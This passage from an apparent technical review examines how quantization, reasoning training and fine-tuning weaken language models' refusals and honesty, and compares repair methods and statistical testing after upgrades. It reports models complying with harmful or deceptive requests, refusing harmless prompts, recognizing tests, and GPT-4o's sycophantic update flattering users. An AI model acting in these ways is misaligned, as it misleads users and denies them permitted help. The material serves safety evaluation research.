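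Some reported losses probably have little to do with rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that use harmless conversations to adjust or train the model during quantization. The table gives the harmful compliance rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 0.3%.

| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% |
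| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 82.0% |

The rates at 8 and 4 bits are nearly the same, although 8-bit rounding errors are far smaller. The most likely cause is the training on harmless data, which can weaken refusals without any quantization.

AWQ involves no such training, but its results show a similar pattern. Averaged over six settings for how randomly the model picks words, Llama's harmful compliance was 24.6% at full precision, 34.6% at 8 bits and 36.4% at 4 bits. The 8-bit figure conflicts with Kaya's 8-bit results. If rounding caused the increase, 8-bit rounding should have caused a much smaller one than 4-bit rounding. Some other difference between the original and quantized setups may be responsible.

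### Larger models and truthfulness

Kadadekar's largest model has 7 billion parameters and Kaya's has 4 billion. If small models are more fragile, large ones may lose less when quantized, but assuming so without testing them is risky.

In one refusal test of a larger model, researchers quantized the model's cache rather than its weights. The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens while the model writes, and developers can store it with fewer bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) includes Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion parameters. With a 4-bit cache, its refusal rate on 320 harmful prompts hardly changed, from 37.5% to 38.4%. But it complied with 15.8% of the prompts it had previously refused, so about 19 lost refusals were offset by about 22 new ones. With a 2-bit cache, its refusal rate fell to 6.6%.

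The audits that Kharinaev and colleagues list cover models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but those audits used multiple-choice questions about topics such as truthfulness and social bias. A multiple-choice test can completely miss a loss of refusals. When they gave one to a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose refusal direction had been deleted, the modified model scored exactly the same as the original.

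Truthfulness has held up well in large models. In *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), Fu, Long and colleagues asked models to label statements true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in. Llama-3.1-70B got 98.0% of the simple statements right at full precision, 97.6% at 4 bits and 97.2% at 2 bits. On a harder set of ambiguous or controversial claims, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to about 75% at both 4 and 2 bits. Smaller models were less reliable at 2 bits. One of two 2-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 93% to 49% on negated statements, no better than guessing, while the other stayed at 92%.

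The paper's abstract describes quantized models as very susceptible to misleading prompts, such as an instruction to lie at all times, but the full-precision models also gave false answers under these prompts. Probes of Llama-3.1-8B's activations separated true statements from false ones about equally well at 16 and 4 bits. The instruction seems to cause the false answers at either precision.

Quantization can also make a model more likely to deceive on request without making its factual answers less accurate. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, 4-bit rounding raised Qwen3-4B's compliance with requests to deceive from 42.7% to 53.7%, but barely changed its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (51.5% before, 51.9% after). AWQ raised compliance by only 2.7 points, which could easily be noise with 300 prompts.

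None of these tests measures abstention. When models answer TruthfulQA in their own words, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model can keep its score by declining questions it could have answered. Llama-3.1-8B's truthfulness barely changed after AWQ quantization, but its share of informative answers fell from 27.5% to 23.3%.

### Repair during quantization

Since developers usually quantize a model just before releasing it, this step is a convenient point to restore lost refusals. Chen and colleagues' method, Q-resafe, uses the original model as a guide. Both models answer the same prompts, and the method treats the original's reply $y_w$ as better than the quantized model's reply $y_l$. It then trains the quantized model to minimize

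$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_Q(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{Q_0}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{Q_0}$ is the quantized model before the repair, $\pi_Q$ is the model in training, $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training favors the original's replies. To save time and protect the model's other abilities, the method updates only the weights that seem most important for safety.

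In a 4-bit build of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful compliance fell with the share of weights updated:

| Share of weights updated | Harmful compliance | Computing time (GPU hours) | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair works well here, but the results don't show that updating fewer weights protects other abilities. Chat quality was highest when the method updated all the weights, so the benefit of updating only selected ones is mainly speed.

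For AWQ, the researchers skipped the training and kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits. Llama's average harmful compliance fell from 36.4% with plain 4-bit AWQ to 25.0%, about the same as the original model's 24.6%. The 16-bit weights make the file larger. If this version also protected 60% of the weights, the method's default share, the model would need about 11 bits per weight instead of 4 and would lose most of the compression.

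Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair damage from earlier fine-tuning. They first train a simple classifier at each layer of the original safety-trained model to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then choose the rounding settings for the fine-tuned model by minimizing

$$(1-y)\,\|Wh-\hat W\hat h\|^2+y\,\lambda\log\!\left(1+e^{-(v^{\top}\hat h+b)}\right).$$

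Here $W$ and $h$ are the weights and activations before rounding, and $\hat W$ and $\hat h$ are the rounded versions. The label $y$ is 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a harmful one, $v$ and $b$ belong to the classifier, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals. The rounded layer should behave as before on harmless requests, while its activations on harmful ones should move further toward the harmful side, where the original model would refuse.

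The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, with 0% to 20% harmful examples mixed in. Quantizing to 8 bits in this way cut the average harmful score from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on a knowledge test fell only from 47.9% to 47.2%. Kaya's 8-bit builds showed no reliable shift in either direction, so ordinary 8-bit rounding probably wouldn't have produced this improvement.

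Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Tan and colleagues tested the repair on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main results measure task accuracy but not refusals of harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from over-refusal.

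## Can safety be restored afterwards, and at what cost?

If an upgrade weakens a model's refusals, the developer can give it more safety training. This usually restores many of the refusals, but it can also make the model worse at the skill it just gained or make it refuse harmless requests.

### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the skill a model loses in safety training. The researchers took s1.1-32B, the reasoning model that lost the most refusals in Cho and colleagues' study, and trained it with SFT on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They compared two data sets. In DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the trace discusses the request at length before the answer.

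The table gives accuracy on AIME24, on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), followed by harmful compliance on 1,000 requests.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
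| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

*SAVeR²* defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from just before safety training to just after it. The tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model 8 points below the original model, which had no reasoning training. SafeChain kept about two thirds of the gain from reasoning training, but the model still complied with harmful requests almost twice as often as the original.

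Some of the responses counted as harmful in these figures are mild. In one example, s1.1 translates an English swear word into Spanish, which the automated judge labels as offensive. After training on DirectRefusal, the model declines, which counts as an improvement, though many people would call it over-refusal. Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal separately.

They repeated the test on two other 32B reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled model and LIMO. DirectRefusal again removed most of the harmful compliance and lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, but it reduced harmful compliance only from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA, and its harmful compliance rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

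### Why the cost varies

Safety training can reduce reasoning accuracy less when its examples resemble the model's own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on DirectRefusal cut the average reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the same examples, rewritten to resemble the model's own output, lowered accuracy only to 48.7%, with similar or better safety. This fits the earlier evidence that a model changes little when it trains on text it would have written anyway. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies the same idea by steering a model toward refusal, having it write its own safety examples, and training it on those.

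Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own replies. *Beyond SFT* compared the two methods, reinforcement learning and SFT, using the prompts from STAR-1, a small set of safety-reasoning examples. In the table, refusals are the share of harmful requests refused on AIR-Bench, and reasoning is the average score on four mathematics and science tests.

| Safety training | DeepSeek 7B, refusals | DeepSeek 7B, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, refusals | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
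|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5% | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 52.7% | 29% | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5% | 51% | 68.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 66% | 55.9% | 58% | 68.5% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results, but SFT on STAR-1 also caused no loss of capability on average. The choice between SafeChain and STAR-1 mattered far more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. The strength of the training probably matters too. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was only a tenth of Huang and colleagues' in these SFT runs. The researchers also limited SafeChain training to a single pass through the data because longer training damaged reasoning.

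Adding reasoning problems to the safety data doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), SafeChain lowered accuracy by about 20% even with such problems mixed in.

Nor does reinforcement learning always restore safety. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. Their own method, ESPG, needs no gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with random noise in the weights, scores their replies, and moves the weights $\theta$ toward the better copies:

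$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t-\alpha\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0).$$

$\hat g_t$ is the direction of the better copies, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the last term pulls the weights back toward their starting values $\theta_0$ with strength $\lambda$.

| VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ESPG | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| ESPG without the pull toward the start | 13.8% | 91.5% |
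| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 15.2% | 88.0% |

ESPG used only 30 prompts, half of them harmless, and brought the model close to Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%, which the researchers treat as its starting point. The comparison with GRPO isn't fair, because GRPO used different prompts and generated about a fifth as many replies. Each result also comes from one training run, and the same AI judge did the scoring in both training and testing.

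### Refusing by template and keyword

A model can have a high refusal rate and still have learned the wrong thing from safety training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models standard safety training, then tested them on both harmless and harmful prompts. Their accuracy figure is an average across mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Model and safety training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
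|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek 7B** | | | |
| None | 46.4% | 1.7% | 67.7% |
| SFT | 90.2% | 48.7% | 62.1% |
| GRPO | 99.9% | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| GRPO with the researchers' changes | 97.1% | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| None | 70.8% | 12.3% | 81.8% |
| SFT | 94.8% | 43.0% | 75.9% |
| GRPO | 99.6% | 34.0% | 77.7% |
| GRPO with the researchers' changes | 98.3% | 18.7% | 78.5% |

After GRPO, the 7B model handled almost every harmful prompt safely, but it also refused three quarters of the harmless ones. Those harmless prompts were chosen because they sound dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. *Beyond SFT* doesn't report a test like this alongside either of its safety scores, so some of its improvement could also be over-refusal.

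Liu and colleagues trace the problem to two shortcuts, one of which is tying refusals to the chat template. Removing the template lowered the 7B model's safe-handling rate by an average of 1.2 points before any safety training, 12.8 points after SFT and 6.5 points after GRPO. Qwen3-4B already lost 13.8 points without its template before the new training, so the training didn't create this weakness in every model.

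The other shortcut is refusing whenever a prompt contains a word such as "exploit", whatever the user wants. Over-refusal kept rising through the first 100 training steps, by which time nearly all replies earned the full reward. GRPO then has little left to teach, because it scores each reply $i$ relative to the others for the same prompt:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)+\epsilon},$$

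where $R_i$ is the reply's reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every reply refuses and earns 1, every $\hat A_i$ is zero. The reward gives the model no reason to distinguish a harmful question about an exploit from a student's question about how to fix one.

The researchers' remedy has two parts. First, they found the words that most affected a model's refusals and had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing those words. They added these prompts to the training and rewarded helpful answers. Second, they trained the model to give the same safe reply when it couldn't attend to the template. Over-refusal in the 7B model was 70% without the harmless prompts. Without the template training, it stayed low, but the average loss from removing the template rose from 3.6 to 12.9 points.

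Adding harmless prompts seems to matter more than how their words are chosen. In the SFT version, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3% with randomly picked words, and to 28.0% with the researchers' own selection. But the random version handled fewer harmful prompts safely.

### Preserving safety during the upgrade

A developer who controls the upgrade can try to prevent the loss of safety instead. The penalties on harmful searches and on movement along a safety direction both do this, while Q-resafe and Q-realign build a repair into quantization. Alssum and colleagues compared several general methods while teaching their safety-trained Llama-2-7B to solve school math problems.

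| Method | Harmful compliance | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% | 24.8% |
| Keep old predictions on stored safety examples (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Block updates that worsen stored safety examples (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Keep the final activations on the new task close to the old ones (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| Protect individual weights important for safety (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% |
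| Merge the weight changes from both trainings afterwards (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% |

DER stores safety prompts $x$ with the scores $z$ that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the upgrade it minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ gives the current model's scores and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Here it worked much better than merging the weights afterwards, at a similar cost in accuracy.

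Over-refusal is harder to judge because Alssum and colleagues measured it only after adding harmful examples to the training data. Models trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts and those trained with LwF refused 3.0%, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. They don't report the rate before the mathematics training, so DER may have preserved existing over-refusal rather than caused it.

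Preserving safety can also limit how much an upgrade improves a model. With Zhu and colleagues' safety-direction penalty, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.3% on GPQA, below both its starting score of 33.3% and the 35.7% it reached with ordinary reasoning training. But its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.4% to 15.0%, so the effect differed between tests. In the 3B model, penalizing seven layers stopped the movement in those layers but not in later ones, and safety didn't recover until the researchers penalized 14 layers.

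### Repair and preservation compared

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, put many of these methods into one software library, SafeTune, and tested them with the same prompts and scoring. The simplest repair is a patch:

$$\theta_{\text{patched}}=\theta_{\text{upgraded}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

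One method takes the difference in weights between a version with extra safety training and one without it, scales it by $\alpha$, and adds it to the upgraded model. This takes seconds and requires no further training of the upgraded model, but the developer needs both of the other versions. Constrained training repeats the upgrade from the original model with a safeguard in place. Unlearning trains the upgraded model not to give harmful answers. The table gives average refusal rates on harmful prompts for four upgrades of Llama models.

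| Model and subject | Original | Upgraded | Patch | Constrained training | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| 8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| 3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The patch worked best when safety losses were small. After larger losses, constrained training and unlearning restored more refusals. But a repaired model can refuse more harmful prompts than the original did (99.1% versus 78.1%). These averages exclude harmless prompts, so they don't show how much of the increase is over-refusal.

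Constrained training didn't reduce the new skill in the two cases with full results. The 8B model scored 8.9 points higher on school mathematics and 10.1 points higher on law than it did after ordinary training. Other methods designed to protect safety during training barely helped. These included Lisa, although it had kept Llama-2-7B's harmful compliance below 7% in Alssum and colleagues' tests when 10% of the training data was harmful. A method's success on one model and data set is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

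On this evidence, a developer who still has the training data should usually try to preserve safety first, while someone who downloads a finished model can only repair it. No study has compared the two approaches on a reasoning upgrade as large as s1.1's.

### What to test in a repaired model

The first test of a repaired model is whether it refuses harmful requests, including ones specific to its job. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals on general safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending decisions, its refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. After they repaired the model and steered its activations, its general refusals rose to 97.5%, above the original 91.5%. But 83.3% of its lending replies used protected traits such as sex or religion as justification, compared with 66.7% originally.

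Testers should also count missing answers separately, because a repair that makes a model run out of space before answering could otherwise look like a safety improvement. In one of Latif and colleagues' tests, VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the harmful prompts. Its unsafe rate was 18.3% among those answers, but would have been 11.7% if the missing ones had counted as safe.

Over-refusal needs its own test. ESPG's training rewarded helpful answers to harmless prompts, but Latif and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal afterwards, though they acknowledge that such a test is necessary. The over-refusal rate can be high after safety training, reaching 41.2% in the distilled model trained with SafePATH.

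The third test of a repair is whether the model keeps its new capability. One repair in Seth and colleagues' comparison reduced accuracy on school mathematics to zero. In another case, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on medical consultations, and its refusals on one safety test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A full-strength patch lowered refusals further, to 13.5%, and cut accuracy on medical questions from 50.6% to 20.7%. At a fifth of the strength, the same patch raised refusals to 72.0% and left accuracy at 50.0%.

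A developer should also run these tests before attempting a repair, because *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that further safety training sometimes made models with robust safeguards less safe. If the upgrade also weakened abstention, the developer should check that separately, since neither Huang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether safety training restores it.

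## Should safety be tested again after every upgrade?

A developer might upgrade a model several times between its safety training and its release, for example by training it to reason, teaching it to use tools and then quantizing it. The developer could test the model's safety after each upgrade, test only the finished system, or skip some tests because similar models have done well.

### Testing each stage

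Testing after each training stage makes it much easier to find the cause of a problem. Kirichenko and colleagues could trace a loss of abstention to reinforcement learning only because Tülu 3's developers had released a checkpoint after every stage. Without intermediate tests, researchers can easily blame the wrong stage. For instance, DeepScaleR's reinforcement learning was blamed for a rise in toxicity, nearly all of which had happened before that stage began.

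Outsiders also often change an open model after its developer has finished testing. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, describes an "unintentional attacker" who weakens a safe model's safety by training it on harmless data. For example, a company might take a model that has learned not to produce nudity and adapt it to classical sculpture. Many of the safety methods in the study broke down after harmless training, though the models still produced good pictures.

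Their benchmark makes such training part of the test. If $\Delta$ is the rise in a model's harmfulness score after the training, its robustness is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

which is 0.5 if nothing changes and falls toward zero as the model becomes more harmful. The developer of an open language model could likewise fine-tune and quantize it before release to see how well its refusals survive. That wouldn't cover changes the developer didn't think of, so whoever makes the last change still has to test the result.

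A test just before release can also come too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public does. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before internal use, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also places alignment testing before internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI describes its guidelines as early and calls full safety cases an aspiration.

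### Testing the finished system

Users interact only with the finished system, and tests of earlier stages can make it look safer or less safe than it is. A filter may block harmful replies that the model would give, while a tool list added at the end may weaken refusals that remained intact through every earlier stage. Upgrades can also cause damage in combination that none of them causes alone.

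OpenAI suspects that this happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. It finished rolling out an update on April 25, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update combined several changes, including changes to memory, user feedback and data freshness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

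Two training changes can together cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.20 lower than a candid one, while user ratings score it 0.35 higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the flattering reply's advantage is $0.8\times(-0.20)+0.2\times0.35=-0.09$, so training discourages flattery. Moving 10 percentage points of the weight to user ratings brings the advantage to −0.035, so training still discourages flattery. Moving another 10 points brings it to +0.02, and training then rewards flattery.

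OpenAI tested the finished update and still missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. It has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block one.

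Testing the finished system helps only if the developer tests for the right things. Sycophancy is closer to a loss of honesty than to a loss of refusals, so a set of harmful requests would probably not have revealed it.

A sensible compromise is to save a checkpoint after each upgrade and test every finished system in full. If the final test shows a loss of safety, the developer can find the harmful upgrade by testing the middle checkpoint and then repeatedly halving the remaining range, which takes three tests for eight upgrades. This works only if one upgrade caused most of the loss and no later upgrade hid it.

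### Relying on the model's family

If models from the same family behave alike, a developer might not need to test every one. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts and found that refusals were more stable within families than between them.

Hasan and Biswas compared model generations using ToxiGen, a set of hateful and harmless statements about different groups of people. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, and over-refusal rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. Qwen models had low over-refusal in every generation. They conclude that, for the generations they tested, results from one model are a reasonable guide to others with similar post-training. They don't claim this will hold for future models.

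The evidence for stability is thin. The audit covers only a few generations of each family and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). ToxiGen may also be so easy that a model could lose many of its refusals and still look stable on it. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model complied with 29.7% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench, another of the four sets, but its highest rate for any group in ToxiGen was 0.59%.

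That distilled model started from a Qwen model, yet Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 0.16% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the distilled model's direct parent was Qwen's mathematics version. The audit treats DeepSeek and Qwen as separate families, so its finding of stability within families doesn't cover upgrades one company makes to another's model.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* reports much larger changes between releases from the same company. The experimenters gave four models 726 prompts, half of them with images, that professional testers had written to provoke harmful replies. They later gave the same prompts to the models' successors, and human annotators rated all the replies. The table shows how often the models gave harmful replies.

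| Earlier and later release | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 6.7% to 27.4% | 4.3% to 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | Under 3% to about 19% | Under 3% to about 20% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 72% to 50% | 63% to 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 36% to 35% | 32% to 34% |

The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives overall rises of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, much smaller than those in the table. The summary also reports a 4% fall for GPT on text-only prompts, but the rates above show a rise of 22 points.

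The change in raters may also explain part of the difference, since 17 people rated the first round and 12 rated the second. But stricter raters can't explain all of it, because Pixtral's rates fell while GPT's and Claude's rose. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often than the older ones.

The two studies used very different prompts, which may be why one found stability and the other found drift. Neither isolates the effect of a single upgrade, because Llama-3.1-8B isn't an upgraded copy of Llama-2-7B and each commercial release combined many changes that outsiders can't see. New generations also normally get safety training, whereas a model may get none after someone fine-tunes or quantizes it. Stability between generations might show only that a company repeats similar safety training each time.

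The model families did rank in the same order in both rounds of the second study, with Claude the safest and Pixtral the least safe. A model's family is therefore some guide to how safe it is compared with its competitors, but a poor guide to whether its latest upgrade made it less safe.

### A workable test

A developer can study the upgrade and the finished system together by giving the same prompts to the upgraded model and its direct parent, each in plain chat and in the final settings. The final settings are the ones users will get, including the system prompt, the precision of the weights, the tools and inputs as long as the product will handle. Suppose the harmful compliance rates look like this:

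| | Plain chat | Final settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct parent** | 5% | 12% |
| **Upgraded model** | 6% | 20% |

In plain chat, the upgraded model looks only 1 point worse than its parent. In the final settings it is 8 points worse, so a chat test would miss most of the damage, much as ordinary refusal scores didn't show the effect of search training on search queries. The parent's rise from 5% to 12% comes from the settings alone, so undoing the upgrade wouldn't remove it.

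The parent can't always run in the final settings. If the upgrade added image input, for example, a tester can give the parent written captions instead, though this makes the comparison less exact. If the product has filters, the tester should run the upgraded model both with and without them. The results without filters show what could happen if a filter fails or someone runs the weights without it.

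The test needs both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. Across Hasan and Biswas's 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance had a correlation of −0.03, so neither rate predicts the other. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Checking text quality can't replace either measurement, since some quantized models wrote as well as before but refused far less.

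To test honesty, the developer should ask both questions that can't be answered even with a search and similar answerable ones, so that a model can't score well by always replying "I don't know".

The test also needs a null comparison, which measures churn when nothing important has changed. The tester can run the parent twice and compare the results. If the parent always picks the most likely token, the tester can instead compare it with a nearly exact copy, such as an 8-bit build. If churn is 10% in the null comparison and 11% after the upgrade, most of the label changes after the upgrade are probably noise.

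The same judge should grade every reply from before and after the upgrade, without knowing which model wrote it. Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about harmful compliance, so it makes sense for people to check some of the labels. They can start with the prompts whose labels changed after the upgrade, because these determine the measured shift.

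Fixed test prompts can miss problems that appear in ordinary use, and a model may recognize the prompts as a test. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that addresses both problems. OpenAI replays earlier conversations, with protections for users' privacy, and has the new model write the replies. For coding agents, it simulates the tool calls so they don't affect real systems. OpenAI reports that this method improved its estimates of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognize the test. Replayed conversations may contain few examples of the most dangerous requests, so they work best alongside fixed prompts.

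### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on churn as well as on the size of the shift. Only prompts whose label changes provide evidence about the direction of a shift. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the number of lost refusals $\ell$ with the number of new refusals $g$:

$$z=\frac{\ell-g}{\sqrt{\ell+g}}.$$

If the upgrade has no real effect, $z$ will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a result outside that range is significant at the 5% level. In the earlier example of 100 harmful prompts, the model lost seven refusals and gained five, so $z=2/\sqrt{12}=0.58$, a difference that chance could easily produce.

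Power is the probability that a test detects a shift that really exists. For churn $c$ and a shift $d$, the number of prompts needed is approximately

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{c}+0.84\sqrt{c-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2},$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With 10% churn and a 3-point shift, $c=0.10$ and $d=0.03$, so

$$n=\frac{(1.96\times0.316+0.84\times0.315)^2}{0.0009}\approx 870.$$

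In a test of that size, about 87 labels would change, because the model would lose roughly 57 refusals and gain 30 new ones. The table shows how the number of prompts varies.

| Churn | 2-point shift | 3-point shift | 5-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 435 | 155 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 625 |

A churn of 10% is realistic, since churn was close to 10% in two of Kaya's three 8-bit comparisons and when GPT-5.4 gained access to tools. With that much churn, a test with 300 prompts, the number that Yan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used, would reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more.

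Testing both versions on the same prompts takes far fewer prompts than testing each on different ones. With different prompts, a tester would need about 1,770 per version to detect a rise in harmful compliance from 10% to 13%.

A test that finds no significant shift doesn't rule one out. With 870 prompts and 10% churn, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points on either side of the measured shift, so a measured shift of zero is compatible with a real rise of up to about 2 points.

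Such small rises can add up over several upgrades. Suppose each of four successive upgrades raises harmful compliance by 1 point. Comparing each model with its direct parent on 870 prompts, with 10% churn, would detect each rise only about 15% of the time. Comparing the final model with the original would detect the total rise of 4 points about 75% of the time, even if churn had doubled to 20%. A developer should therefore compare the finished model with both its direct parent and the original safety-trained version.

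The calculation applies separately to harmful requests, harmless requests and unanswerable questions. Running several tests also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 23% for five independent measures each tested at the 5% level. Testing each at the 1% level lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of prompts needed per measure from 870 to about 1,300.

An average can also hide a few very dangerous replies. If a model refuses all 50 prompts about weapons, it could still comply with as many as 6% of such prompts. After 870 refusals in a row, that upper bound falls to about 0.3%. For the most serious harms, a developer should set an absolute limit on compliance and test enough prompts to check it, regardless of the average shift.

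### Which changes trigger a new evaluation

OpenAI's published frameworks require new evaluations mainly when an upgrade makes a model more capable or its use riskier. A loss of refusals or honesty doesn't necessarily trigger them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

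OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI records its assessment of each covered model in a Model Report and must update the report if the reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold.

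| Change | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Covered if it brings an unexpectedly significant rise in capability | New report if it materially changes capability and undermines the earlier assessment |
| New tools or features | Covered if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | New report if they materially increase risk and undermine the earlier assessment |
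| OpenAI's own distilled or quantized version | Usually no extra measures if the original was below the "High" risk threshold and capability hasn't risen significantly | No specific rule |
| Release of the weights | Covered if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | No specific rule |
| A version made by someone else | No specific rule | No specific rule |

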